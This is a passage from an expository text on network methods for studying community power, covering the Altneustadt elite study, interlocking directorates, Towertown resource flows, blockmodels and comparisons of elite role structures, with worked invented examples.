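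The picture cannot contain loops, because sets that could reach each other would have merged into one. It therefore shows which groups name people in other groups without being named in return. But the sets are more loosely connected than the word "clique" usually implies. The mayor in the example did not name the head of the hospital, and a set of 20 people could be one long circle in which each person names only the next.

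Condensation also shows that some distances are infinite. In the example, no path leads from the mayor's set to the unionists or back, so the researcher has to choose a number for the distance between them before drawing a map. The larger the number, the farther apart the two groups appear. If the researcher ignores the direction of the ties, the mayor is 2 steps from the unionist whom the teacher named, and the teacher becomes the bridge between the two groups, although nobody in either group named him.

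The existence of two cliques complicates the idea of an integrative core. Pappi expects to find the people who hold the town together on the council, but party politicians sit there too, and he describes parties as lasting coalitions by definition. The people whose task is to coordinate the town are therefore also the most clearly divided into camps. To deal with this, he distinguishes two pictures of local power. In the institutional picture, the main difference in power is between the centre and the periphery, and the researcher asks whether the parties represent the peripheral sectors equally. In the political picture, the main difference is between the coalitions, and what matters is how far the stronger coalition leads and who has power inside it.

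The cliques fit the town's politics better. A CDU leader in the middle of the dominant clique could have great influence over the town but be far from everyone in the SPD, and would not look especially integrative on a map of the whole elite. In the example of nine leaders, G is close to both parties, but nobody would infer from G's two ties that G runs the town.

It would help to know whether a dominant clique is one with more members, more of the important posts or more success in decisions, since a clique can have one of these without the others. Of the three, only success in decisions is evidence of influence that does not depend on the map or the list of leaders.

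### A causal model of ties

In *A causal modelling approach to the study of a community elite's influence*, Laumann, Verbrugge and Pappi (1974) moved from describing the influence structure to explaining it. Laumann and Pappi's 1976 book includes a chapter on the approach, written with Lois Verbrugge. The chapter proposes a general causal model, explains how they measured the variables, and ends with estimates and some caveats.

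How to read the map depends on how the ties formed, because any influence that comes with a central position could have different sources. If people discuss town affairs mainly with their business partners, the centre of the discussion network may simply be made up of people with money. If they do business with people they met in politics, the same centre may reflect political work.

To estimate a causal model, researchers have to decide in advance which variables can affect which others. The following order is only an illustration. Let $B$, $S$ and $D$ stand for how close two leaders are in the business, social and discussion networks, each on a standardized scale. Suppose that business contact leads to social contact, and social contact to discussion:

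$$S = pB + u, \qquad D = qS + v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are everything else that affects the two relations, and the model assumes that they are unrelated to each other and to $B$. The model then implies three correlations:

$$r_{BS} = p, \qquad r_{SD} = q, \qquad r_{BD} = pq$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, business and discussion should correlate at 0.30. Suppose the survey instead gives a correlation of 0.45. Business contact then has to be connected with discussion in some way that does not run through social contact, and a regression with both variables puts the direct effect at

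$$\frac{0.45 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.23$$

This could be a real effect of doing business together, or it could come from something the model leaves out. Party is an obvious candidate, since the town had a CDU clique and an SPD clique. Belonging to the same party may well lead two leaders both to do business together and to discuss town affairs.

A more basic problem is that even a correlation of exactly 0.30 would not show which relation came first. If the order is reversed, so that discussing town affairs leads people to become friends and friends then do business, the correlation between discussion and business is still 0.5 times 0.6, or 0.30. It is also 0.30 if friendship comes first and leads separately to the other two. All three accounts imply the same correlations, and a survey from March and April 1971 cannot distinguish them, so the researchers chose one by assuming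 an order. The reverse order is easy to believe in a small town. Two councillors might plan a vote together and get on well, and a year later one might sell the other insurance.

A large number of cases can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Models of ties normally treat each pair of people as a case, so 46 leaders produce 1,035 cases. But each leader appears in 45 pairs, so one unusually sociable person affects all 45. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will usually be too small.

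Interviewing the elite again could help show whether business partners in 1971 later became friends or friends later became business partners. Pappi returned to the town with Peter Kappelhoff and Christian Melbeck for a second study, Altneustadt II, of how its elite had changed. They recorded the organizations more precisely, along with the leading positions elite members held in them. Even a second study cannot fully settle the order of events, since some leaders will have left the elite in between, perhaps partly because of their ties.

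### Other ways to reach the centre

A leader may be at the centre of the discussion network because he is good company. The study measured discussion and social contact separately, which helps to detect such cases. Somebody who coordinates the town should be more central in discussion than in social life, while somebody who is merely popular should be more central in social life. This test depends on respondents keeping the two questions apart, which the experiments on informant accuracy put in doubt. The cliques also complicate the comparison, because if leaders choose their private company along party lines, informal contact is already partly political, and the researcher cannot subtract it from discussion to isolate influence.

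Inflated claims of important contacts can also move people towards the centre. In his later research on national policy, Pappi applied the strict rule and counted only information flows that both the sender and the receiver confirmed.

How the researchers choose the leaders may matter even more. Let the list in the invented example contain $c$ people from the first party and $s$ from the second, with the same pattern of ties as before. The distances from C1 and from G to everyone else then add up to

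$$\text{C1: } c + 3s - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{G: } 2c + 2s - 2$$

C1 is more central than G whenever $c$ is at least $s + 2$. With five people from each party, G is the most central, with a sum of 18 against 19 for C1 and S1. With three from the first party and five from the second, S1 is the most central. C1, S1 and G talk to the same kinds of people in every case, and only the number of people listed from each party changes.

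If one party really has more influential members, a good list should include more of them, and a centre on that party's side reflects a fact about the town. But a party with a council majority also tends to hold more of the posts that put people on a positional list. This moves the centre of the map towards its members, so the map partly reflects the election result.

Reputed influence is not a fully independent check. Pappi later proposed measuring each person's power by how often the others on the list name them as influential. Suppose the nine leaders simply name the people they talk to. C1 receives five nominations, C2 to C5 four each, S1 three, and G, S2 and S3 two each. The correlation between nominations and the sum of distances is −0.61. Central people have a much higher reputation for influence, as the principle of integrative centrality predicts, even though nobody in the example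 has influenced anything.

The selection of the elite can also make the evidence for the principle look weaker. Laumann and Pappi chose the elite by reputation, so they were unlikely to interview people with very little reputed influence. Reputation therefore varies less among the 46 leaders than in the town as a whole, which tends to weaken any correlation with centrality. A weak correlation among the leaders could exist alongside a strong one among all the people who try to affect town affairs, and a strong correlation among the leaders could also be misleading.

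Pappi complained in 1981 that research on local power still lacked an approach whose results critics could not dismiss from the start as artefacts of the method. His remedy was to measure lasting structure separately from decisions, because he wanted to rule out the possibility that some people belong to the elite while others decide. This separation does not settle which measure to use, because distance is only one way to describe a position. Burt, for example, used the same Altneustadt data to describe leaders by their patterns of relations.

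## Ties between organizations: shared leaders, money, information and support

The nodes of the Altneustadt network were people, but many of them mattered in the town because of their positions in organizations. A bank director who retires, for example, keeps his friends, but his say over the bank's loans passes to his successor. Other researchers therefore treated organizations themselves as the actors, linking them by shared leaders or by the money, information and support that passed between them.

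Some evidence for this approach comes from a 1963 study by Linton Freeman and his colleagues, which compared reputations with participation in decisions in a single community. *Interorganizational Dimensions of Participation and Power in Community Planning* (Bishop, 1974) reports that the two methods agreed only 33% of the time in picking 32 top leaders. People with a reputation for power had often stayed out of the decisions, but they generally headed organizations that took part. When the researchers credited each head with the participation of everybody in the organization, agreement rose to 65%.

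Part of that rise may be due only to the size of the organizations. Large organizations have well-known heads and send more people to hearings and committees, so the new score would match reputation more closely even if the heads took no interest in what their staff did there.

### Counting shared leaders

To link organizations through their leaders, researchers start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each organization. Let $L_{pi} = 1$ if person $p$ holds a leading post in organization $i$, and $L_{pi} = 0$ otherwise. The number of leaders that organizations $i$ and $j$ share is

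$$W_{ij} = \sum_p L_{pi} L_{pj}$$

because the product is 1 only for somebody who has a post in both. In matrix notation this is $W = L^{\top}L$, where $L^{\top}$, the transpose, is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Domhoff calls the technique membership network analysis and cites a 1974 paper by the sociologist Ronald Breiger for it.

Here is an invented town with five leaders and four organizations:

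| | Bank | Hospital | Chamber of Commerce | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the transpose by the table gives the ties between organizations:

| | Bank | Hospital | Chamber of Commerce | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chamber of Commerce | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
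| Union | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The diagonal shows how many leaders each organization has, and the other cells show how many leaders each pair of organizations shares. Multiplying in the opposite order, $LL^{\top}$, gives the ties between people. P1 and P2, for example, share two organizations.

The Chamber shares two leaders with the bank and two with the hospital. The bank has only two leaders and the hospital has three, so the Chamber shares a larger proportion of the bank's leaders even though the counts are equal. Large boards also tend to share more people with other boards simply because they have more members.

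The hospital is the most central organization in the example. It has a tie to each of the others, and the bank and the Chamber can reach the union only through it. But a hospital that depends partly on donations has good reason to fill its board with prominent people from all over town, so it could be central because it needs them. Readers can't tell from the table whether this is the case or the hospital runs the town.

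P1 alone accounts for three of the six links between organizations. A person with $k$ posts creates $k(k-1)/2$ links, so someone with eight posts creates 28, some of them between organizations that have no other dealings. If that person dies, the links disappear immediately, although the organizations may not notice any change.

The multiplication also discards information. Suppose that in one town a single person helps to lead three organizations, each of which has one more leader with no other post. In another town three people lead the three organizations, each holding posts in a different pair. Both towns produce the same table of ties, in which every organization has two leaders and shares one with each of the others. But one person can coordinate all three organizations only in the first town. Researchers interested in influence should therefore keep the original table.

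### People who lead several organizations

In a study published in 1970, Robert Perrucci and Marc Pilisuk looked for power in a town by identifying leaders who connected its organizations. As Bishop describes it, they listed everyone who held an executive or policy-making position in any organization in the community. Of these people, 26, or 2%, held such positions in three or more organizations, so the full list must have had about 1,300 names. Perrucci and Pilisuk then matched these 26 interorganizational leaders with comparable people from the other 98%, and found that the interorganizational leaders consistently scored higher on several measures of power.

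People with posts in many organizations meet more people, who may name them as powerful simply because they know them. Perrucci and Pilisuk found that the boards of 11 of the 26 interorganizational leaders overlapped so much that the 11 formed a closed network. These 11 had more reputed influence than the other interorganizational leaders and were more alike socially. Exposure can't easily account for the difference in influence, because both groups had the same number of posts.

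The existence of a linked group is less remarkable than it may seem. Suppose 26 people each hold posts in three organizations, chosen at random from 100. The probability that two of them share at least one organization is

$$1 - \frac{97 \cdot 96 \cdot 95}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98} \approx 0.09$$

so each person would share an organization with about two of the other 25 on average. That is usually enough to connect most of them, directly or through others, without anybody having planned it. A tightly closed group of 11 would be harder to get by chance, but the better evidence is that its members had more reputed influence than people who were equally busy elsewhere.

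Even this comparison does not show whether the links mattered. People who keep meeting each other on boards are probably on the boards that other prominent people want to join, such as the main bank's and the hospital's. The 11 might owe their reputation to the importance of these organizations rather than to the connections between them. Testing this would require comparing leaders of equally important organizations who differ only in whether their boards overlap.

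Perrucci and Pilisuk concluded that power belongs less to individuals than to their roles in organizations. According to Bishop, they argued that the 11 commanded more resources than any similar number of people, and that such a closed group would probably use those resources on the same side of an issue. The second claim is weaker, because two directors of the same hospital can oppose each other over a new shopping centre, and may have learned that they disagree by serving together.

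*Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, a replication in a small Midwestern community, reports that the pool of organizations and leaders had more than doubled since the first study, but that only a small group of people still connected organizations. Within that group, an even smaller one had close business and personal ties and shared values. Shared values make common action more likely, but they don't show that it happened.

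The leaders who connected organizations now represented private business far more than before. The structure survived this change of leaders, which fits Perrucci and Pilisuk's emphasis on roles, since personal gifts can hardly explain its survival. But the replication also found that both personal and positional resources mattered for becoming a leader. Economic resources were associated with general influence in the community but did not help people move up to the higher levels of leadership. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that people are at the top because of the money behind them.

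### Which way influence runs through a shared leader

A table of shared leaders is symmetric, because a bank shares as many leaders with a hospital as the hospital does with the bank. The table therefore cannot show that one organization influences the other. Researchers can add a direction by recording where each person mainly works. If someone works full-time at the bank and also sits on the hospital's board, researchers can draw an arrow from the bank to the hospital.

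This arrow shows where P1 comes from, but influence may run the other way. The bank may have wanted somebody on the hospital's board to monitor a loan. Or the hospital may have invited a banker in the hope of easier credit, and so be trying to influence the bank. P1 may also have joined because a relative was treated at the hospital. Mizruchi notes in *Social Network Analysis* that researchers hold several competing views of the role of shared directors.

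Domhoff complains that there is far too little research on how boards relate to the levels below them and to other organizations, partly because researchers have trouble getting access. Some organizational theorists think that managers control their boards. If they are right, a bank gains very little from a seat on a hospital's board.

*Interlocks and interactions*, from Who Rules America?, describes a search of large databases that matched people's names to find shared owners, directors and trustees. All of the Fortune 500 companies turned out to belong to the larger corporate network. If every company is connected, being connected can't explain why some have more influence than others, so researchers have to look at the number and pattern of the links.

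Timing can help show which organization influenced the other. Mizruchi cites a study of "poison pills", which companies adopt to make hostile takeovers more expensive. Companies were more likely to adopt one if they shared directors with companies that had already done so. Because those companies had acted first, the later adopters can't have been the source of the idea. Shared directors may have passed it on, but companies that share directors may also be alike in other ways, including their exposure to takeovers.

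Mizruchi compared the political donations of pairs of large American manufacturers, expecting firms with shared directors to support similar candidates. Indirect links, in which both firms shared directors with the same third firm, were more strongly associated with similar donations than direct links were. One explanation he offers is that indirectly linked firms hear the same information from several common sources. If so, two firms can behave alike without either influencing the other, and the influence may come from the sources they share.

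Bishop tested the connection between people and organizations more directly by surveying 111 members of a community planning agency, where volunteers served on committees and many represented outside organizations. He measured members' influence in the agency by asking committee members to rate the value of each other's contributions. An organization's power had little relationship with its representative's influence, although Bishop had expected representatives of powerful organizations to have more. How often members attended correlated most strongly with their organization's influence on them as representatives.

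This is evidence against measuring a person's influence by simply adding up the power of the organizations they help to lead. However, it comes from one agency that could not make binding decisions, and members can contribute well to a discussion without getting their way. A hospital's size might matter more when a committee has money to distribute. Still, colleagues did not put the representatives of powerful organizations at the top, although a researcher working from the agency's membership list would have.

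Baldassarri and Diani (2007), studying networks of civic organizations, call a link a transaction if the organizations only exchange information and resources, and regard it as a deeper bond if they also share core members. A researcher who collects only the names of board members will miss the transactions, which were the main subject of the Towertown study.

### Money, information and support in Towertown

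Towertown lay about 60 miles from a large metropolitan centre. It had 32,000 people and a state university with almost 24,000 students. *Interorganizational Resource Links in Towertown, U.S.A* (Andrews and Herzberg, 1985) describes how sociologists from the University of Chicago gathered information on the town's formal organizations as part of a larger study. They identified 109 organizations, including every manufacturing firm with more than 20 employees, along with banks, law firms, service clubs, unions, city departments, political organizations, the media, health and welfare institutions, schools and churches.

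This boundary is nominalist. Its advantage is that, unlike the people in Altneustadt, organizations did not get onto the list by being known as influential. The network could include organizations with no influence, so the researchers could compare influential organizations with others. But the boundary leaves out the state government, which probably mattered a great deal to a town with a large state university.

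*Interorganizational resource networks* (Galaskiewicz and Marsden, 1978) analysed the flows of money, information and support among 73 of 109 organizations. Although this is two thirds of the organizations, it covers less than half of the possible directed ties for each resource (73 × 72 = 5,256, compared with 109 × 108 = 11,772).

Let $x^{r}_{ij} = 1$ if resource $r$ flows from organization $i$ to organization $j$. This record has a direction, unlike a count of shared leaders, but it omits the size of the flow. A gift of $10,000 is recorded as a 1 whether it is half of a small charity's budget or almost nothing to a hospital.

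With three resources and two directions, a pair of organizations can have any of $2^6 = 64$ combinations of flows. Galaskiewicz and Marsden looked for three kinds of pattern in them:

| Pattern | Definition | Result in Towertown |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual | The same resource flows both ways: $x^{r}_{ij} = x^{r}_{ji} = 1$ | Strongest for information, weakest for money |
| Multiplex | Two resources flow in the same direction: $x^{r}_{ij} = x^{s}_{ij} = 1$ | Present for all three pairs of resources |
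| Exchange | Two resources flow in opposite directions: $x^{r}_{ij} = x^{s}_{ji} = 1$ | Information with money, and information with support, but not money with support |

### What counts as a pattern

Some flows will match up by accident, so the researcher needs to know how many matches to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organizations report 528 flows of information out of the 5,256 possible, or about 10%. If flows in the two directions were unrelated, about 1% of the 2,628 pairs would have both, which is roughly 27 pairs. Now suppose the survey finds 78 mutual pairs. They account for 156 of the 528 flows, and the other 372 go one way only. The probability of a flow from $j$ to $i$ is then

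$$\frac{156}{528} \approx 0.30 \;\text{ if } i \text{ also informs } j, \qquad \frac{372}{4728} \approx 0.08 \;\text{ if } i \text{ does not}$$

This is a strong tendency towards mutual flows, though organizations reciprocating may not explain all of it. If the newspaper, the city administration and a few others send and receive far more information than everyone else, many flows between them will be mutual just because they are so active. A good model therefore has to allow for differences in activity, as Pappi's model of nominations among sectors does.

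Money ties are only weakly mutual because a payment usually buys something other than money. A factory that pays a law firm, for example, gets legal advice in return. The survey did not record this advice because it covered only three resources, and advice to a client counts as a service. A one-way flow of money may therefore be half of an even trade, and it does not show that either organization has power over the other.

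Exchanges of money for information have at least two plausible origins. A foundation might require the clinics it supports to send reports, in which case information follows money. Or a clinic might keep local businesses informed about its work until one of them decides to donate. Both cases look the same in a network diagram, with money going one way and information the other. Galaskiewicz and Marsden suggest that information flows are crucial in shaping the other flows and may be a precondition for more elaborate networks. The clinic that wins over donors fits this account, but the foundation that demands reports does not. Researchers would need repeated surveys to find out which case is more common.

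Some research on other towns also suggests that existing links come first. Bishop reports a 1970 study in which the sociologist Herman Turk examined how networks of organizations formed around new anti-poverty programmes. The effect of a community's need for such a programme depended on how well its organizations were already connected, both locally and with the outside. Turk concluded that these connections were necessary for cooperation, though his result concerns organizational links in general, not information in particular.

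Galaskiewicz and Marsden found that money and support tended to flow in the same direction, as if organizations backed those they also paid. They found no tendency for organizations to receive support from those they paid, which one might expect if businesses bought backing for their plans. This lack of exchange is perhaps the most interesting result for a study of influence, and it counts against the crudest picture of local politics, in which whoever pays can demand support in return.

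This result does not rule out influence through money. A few important organizations may buy support even if there is no general tendency across the 73. Donors may also get something in return that no survey of flows records. If a charity keeps quiet about pollution because the polluter is its main donor, the polluter gets what it wants, but the only recorded tie is the donation. This is the problem of nondecisions again, and better data on flows would not solve it.

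Multiplex flows can also reflect friendship more than bargaining. Mizruchi describes Brian Uzzi's research on the New York garment industry, where firms planning to move production abroad warned their suppliers months in advance. The warning gave suppliers a reason to do worse work on the remaining orders, so a purely self-interested firm would have kept quiet. Uzzi attributed the warnings to close social relations in the industry. A record like Towertown's would show money and information both running from the firm to the supplier, just as it would if the firm were telling the supplier what to do.

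### Central organizations and political success

Joseph Galaskiewicz developed the Towertown research into a book, *Exchange networks and community politics* (1979), based on his University of Chicago thesis. Mizruchi cites his work from that year as one of the few early demonstrations that an organization's centrality was associated with identifiable outcomes, in this case a greater likelihood of political success. This mattered for the whole approach because critics often complained that network analysts described structure elegantly without showing that it had consequences.

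Success is a better test than reputed influence, which may reflect only an organization's contacts. Informants' opinions of the organization don't change whether a school was built or a road was moved.

However, centrality and success could still be associated for reasons other than influence. Other organizations may seek ties with a proven winner, in which case success causes centrality. A central organization may also succeed because it knows more. If it hears from all sides in a dispute and joins whichever is ahead, it will win almost every time without affecting the outcome. This is a particular concern in the information network, where the most central organization is well placed to learn early how a decision will turn out. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what each organization wanted before the sides formed, and whether the result would have been different without that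 organization.

The direction of the flows also matters. Suppose a bank gives money to 12 organizations and a charity receives money from 12. If a researcher ignores direction, both have a degree of 12 in the money network. With direction, the bank has an out-degree of 12 and the charity an in-degree of 12, and a theory that giving money brings influence predicts high influence for the bank and low influence for the charity. In the information network, it is less clear which direction should indicate influence. A newspaper sends information to everyone because that is its business, while an organization may receive a lot of information because everyone wants its approval. The claim that central organizations have influence is therefore several hypotheses, one for each combination of resource and direction.

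Giving an organization money does not always bring power over it either. Provan, Beyer and Kruytbosch (1980), in *Environmental Linkages and Power in Resource-Dependence Relations Between Organizations*, studied a local United Way, a charity that raises money for other charities, and 46 of its member agencies. In a map of the money flows, the United Way is the centre of a star and the agencies all have the same position around it. The researchers asked whether the balance of power changed when agencies had links to other parts of the community on which the United Way relied. For example, an agency whose board includes some of the biggest donors may be hard to cut off. This advantage becomes visible only when the researcher adds shared leaders to the map.

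A later study of two communities, *Positions, Roles, and Dependencies in a Community Interorganization System*, used the same kinds of flow and examined how an organization's perceived influence varied with its position in the network. It distinguished organizations that generate, consume or transmit money, rather than only counting ties.

Researchers still use ties between organizations to describe how power is distributed in a community. MDRC's *Power in Community Networks* compares two Chicago neighbourhoods and reports that, in public policy and organizing, very few organizations hold most of the power and influence in Austin, while in Little Village these are spread more evenly. It calls the distribution across a whole network centralization. Freeman's version of this measure, for degree, adds up how far each actor falls short of the most central one and divides by the largest possible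 total:

$$\frac{\sum_k \left( C_D^{\max} - C_D(k) \right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

A star scores 1 because one actor is tied to all the others, who are tied only to that actor. A network in which everybody is tied to everybody else scores 0. The chain of five from the first section scores 2/12, or about 0.17, because three actors have two ties and the other two each have one fewer.

A score like this lets researchers compare neighbourhoods without deciding which organization matters most, but it measures only how the ties are arranged. If one foundation funds every other organization in a neighbourhood and there are no other ties, the network scores 1. It would also score 1 if the only ties came from a volunteer group sending every other organization a newsletter.

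## Grouping leaders and organizations by the pattern of their ties

Centrality scores rank actors from the centre of a network to its edge. In the 1970s the Harvard sociologist Harrison White and his colleagues proposed sorting actors into groups instead. Actors are placed in the same group if they have the same ties to the same others. The researcher then looks for power in the relations between groups, such as which groups pay or consult others.

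White, Boorman and Breiger (1976), in *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. I. Blockmodels of Roles and Positions*, contrasted this method with spatial maps like those of Altneustadt's elite. Such a map places everyone at some distance from everyone else. They suspected that the most important feature of a social network is its holes, the places where ties are missing, and doubted that any map could represent these well.

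### The same ties to the same others

Two actors are structurally equivalent if they have identical ties to and from every other actor. Faust and Wasserman (1992), in *Blockmodels*, define this for any number of relations. Let $x_{ijr} = 1$ if actor $i$ has a tie to actor $j$ in relation $r$, and $x_{ijr} = 0$ otherwise. Then $i$ and $j$ are structurally equivalent if, for every other actor $k$ and every relation $r$,

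$$x_{ikr} = x_{jkr} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{kir} = x_{kjr}$$

The condition leaves out ties between $i$ and $j$, so equivalent actors may be close partners or may never have met. Two rival newspapers with the same advertisers and sources are equivalent, although a search for cliques would not group them together.

François Lorrain and White introduced the idea in 1971. *The class of all regular equivalences* (Borgatti and Everett, 1989) quotes a passage in which they called equivalent actors "substitutable". This matters for influence because an organization with many ties may still be easy to replace if another organization has the same ones.

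### A blockmodel of six organizations

In an invented town, a bank and a factory each give money to a foundation and a community fund, which each pass money on to a clinic and a shelter. The table lists the organizations alphabetically. A 1 means the organization in the row gives money to the one in the column.

| | Bank | Clinic | Factory | Foundation | Fund | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
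| Bank | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clinic | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Foundation | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Fund | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Shelter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The bank and the factory give to the same organizations and receive from none, so they are equivalent. The foundation and the fund form another equivalent pair, and so do the clinic and the shelter. The next step is to rearrange the rows and columns so that equivalent organizations are next to each other:

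| | Bank | Factory | Foundation | Fund | Clinic | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundation | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Shelter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The table now consists of nine blocks, each two rows high and two columns wide, and each block contains only ones or only zeros. Writing one number for each block gives the reduced table, which White and his colleagues call an image:

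| | Givers | Intermediaries | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Givers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intermediaries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blockmodel consists of this image and the list of who is in which group. If a study covers several relations, each has its own image, but the groups are the same in all of them.

Real data almost never fit this well. Suppose the factory stops giving to the foundation, and the bank starts giving to the clinic directly. If the researcher keeps the same three groups, some blocks contain both ones and zeros, and the researcher needs a rule for turning each into a single number. Most rules use the density of the block, which is the number of ties in it divided by the number possible. Faust and Wasserman describe several, three of which give these results:

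| Block | Density | 1 if there is any tie | 1 only if all ties are present | 1 if density is at least the overall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Givers to intermediaries | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Givers to recipients | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediaries to recipients | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall density is 8/30, or about 0.27, so the bank's gift to the clinic narrowly fails to count under the last rule. If a single tie is enough, the givers appear to deal directly with the recipients and to need the intermediaries less. If all ties must be present, the intermediaries appear to hand out money without receiving any.

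White and his colleagues paid most attention to empty blocks. They argued that people do not keep up every tie open to them, that surveys limit how many names they can give, and that some people conceal ties. A few missing ties in a block therefore mean little, but a completely empty block suggests that something separates the two groups. Small blocks, however, are often empty by chance. If ties are placed at random with an overall density of 0.27, a block of four possible ties has a 29% chance of being empty, while a block of 30 has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000.

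### Reading power from relations between groups

With two groups and one relation, there are 16 possible images, or 10 if the order of the groups doesn't matter. Three of them correspond to familiar ideas about elites. Here A and B are groups of leaders, and a 1 means that members of one group say they look to members of the other group or of their own.

| Pattern | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
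|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre and periphery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two camps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two correspond roughly to the institutional and political pictures of local power that Pappi distinguished. A centrality score can't show which pattern a town has, because it produces a ranking from centre to edge whatever the pattern. Borgatti and Everett (2000), in *Models of core/periphery structures*, list Laumann and Pappi's book among many works that use the idea of a core and periphery, and find that some of their own models of this pattern are closely related to centrality measures. Centrality measures therefore suit a town with one core better than a town with two camps.

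In the earlier example of nine leaders, S1 connects the smaller party to everyone else and C2 is an ordinary member of the larger party, yet closeness gave them the same score. Structural equivalence separates them. It groups C2 with C3, C4 and C5 because all four have the same contacts, and leaves S1 in a group of one.

Popularity can also be measured within a group rather than across the whole network. In a network of biomedical researchers that White and his colleagues analysed, one scientist had more contacts overall than another but fewer within the group they shared. An overall count would rank someone with contacts in many places above someone known to every colleague in the group, even though the latter may well have more influence there.

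Burt applied a related approach to the Altneustadt data. He divided the elite into statuses, each defined by a role-set, a characteristic pattern of relations with the others. He examined the form of these role-sets, which relations distinguished them, and how resources were associated with prestige. The link between resources and prestige matters most for inferring influence because studying it requires information from outside the network. If leaders with money or high office also had the most prestige, their ties might result from what they controlled, which the pattern of ties alone could not show.

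### Generators, transmitters and consumers

The three groups in the invented town correspond to roles that *Positions, Roles, and Dependencies in a Community Interorganization System* distinguishes in two real communities. Generators supply a resource, consumers receive it, and transmitters do both. The study looked for structurally equivalent roles in networks of money, information and moral support. An organization can have different roles in different networks. A bank, for example, may supply money but mainly receive information. Adding the three networks together would hide these differences.

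For the money network, the study used loglinear models, the same family as Pappi's model of nominations, to analyse dependence on the three roles across the whole community. It also analysed local dependencies within the network, which can differ from the community-wide pattern. For example, a clinic may depend heavily on transmitters in general but not on any particular one if several would fund it.

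The study also related reputed influence to organizations' positions in the whole network, which allows a more exact test than counting ties. In the invented town, informants should name the bank and the factory if supplying money brings influence, or the foundation and the fund if deciding who gets the money matters more. Even then, a fund that only passes on money as its donors instruct may be well known but have very little say in who gets it.

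### The dispute over comparing towns

Pappi also thought that researchers could compare towns by the relations between their sectors, but not by statements about persons. He took up Breiger's 1979 call for an "operational theory" of community elites. To Pappi, this meant that researchers must be able to test their ideas about structure, show how it affects local decisions and explain how it changes. The researcher chooses Pappi's sectors in advance, whereas a blockmodel forms groups from the ties alone. Researchers can therefore use a blockmodel to check whether a sector is a group at all. If business leaders from the two main parties have ties to entirely different people, it makes little sense to treat business as one actor.

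Structural equivalence can't match groups across towns, however. Altneustadt's mayor has no ties to anyone in Towertown, so the two towns' mayors can't have the same ties to the same others. Even within a town, two family doctors with different patients are not structurally equivalent, although most people would say they have the same role. Borgatti and Everett cite a similar objection by Sailer. Regular equivalence avoids the problem by requiring only that actors have ties to the same kinds of others.

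Breiger and Pattison (1978), in *The Joint Role Structure of Two Communities' Elites*, compared relations instead of people. Relations can combine into new ones. A mother's sister is an aunt, for example, and in a town, business and friendship ties could combine into "a friend of a business partner". The role structure consists of all such combinations and the equations among them. If the friends of a group's friends always belong to the same groups as its own friends, then "friend of a friend" equals "friend".

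Breiger and Pattison reported that the elites of two small cities shared features of this structure. They interpreted these features using Mark Granovetter's idea of the strength of weak ties. Granovetter argued in 1973 that close friends tend to know the same people, so new information often comes from acquaintances.

The dispute was about what "shared" means here, which a small invented example can show. Leaders in two towns say whom they ask for advice, and each town has two groups. In Northtown, the upper group asks only its own members, and the lower group asks both groups. In Southtown, each group asks only the other. Let $A$ stand for "adviser" and $AA$ for "adviser's adviser". Multiplying the images, and writing 1 for any positive number, gives

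$$\text{Northtown: } A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AA = A$$

$$\text{Southtown: } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AAA = A$$

Breiger and Pattison used the joint homomorphic reduction, which simplifies both structures until they match. It treats two relations as equal if they are equal in either town or if their equality follows from such equations. Here it gives $AA = A$, which is false in Southtown, where a person's adviser belongs to the other group and the adviser's adviser belongs to the person's own. The equations true in both towns are $AAA = A$ and those that follow from it.

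McConaghy (1981), in *The Common Role Structure Improved Blockmodeling Methods Applied to Two Communities' Elites*, argued that the joint reduction does not show what two populations have in common. She defined a common role structure, calculated it for the two elites, and introduced a new measure of similarity. She found that the elites had very different role structures and did not share the relative strength of ties that Breiger and Pattison had claimed. Bonacich (1981) also criticized technical aspects of the algebra that Scott Boorman and White had developed for such comparisons.

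Pattison (1981), in *A Reply to McConaghy*, traced the disagreement to whether a role structure is described by the equations that define it or by the simplifications it allows. She considered simplifications potentially more useful, mainly because researchers can connect them with relations in the original blockmodel. In Southtown, for example, merging "adviser" with "adviser's adviser" gives a relation that one could call "reachable through advice".

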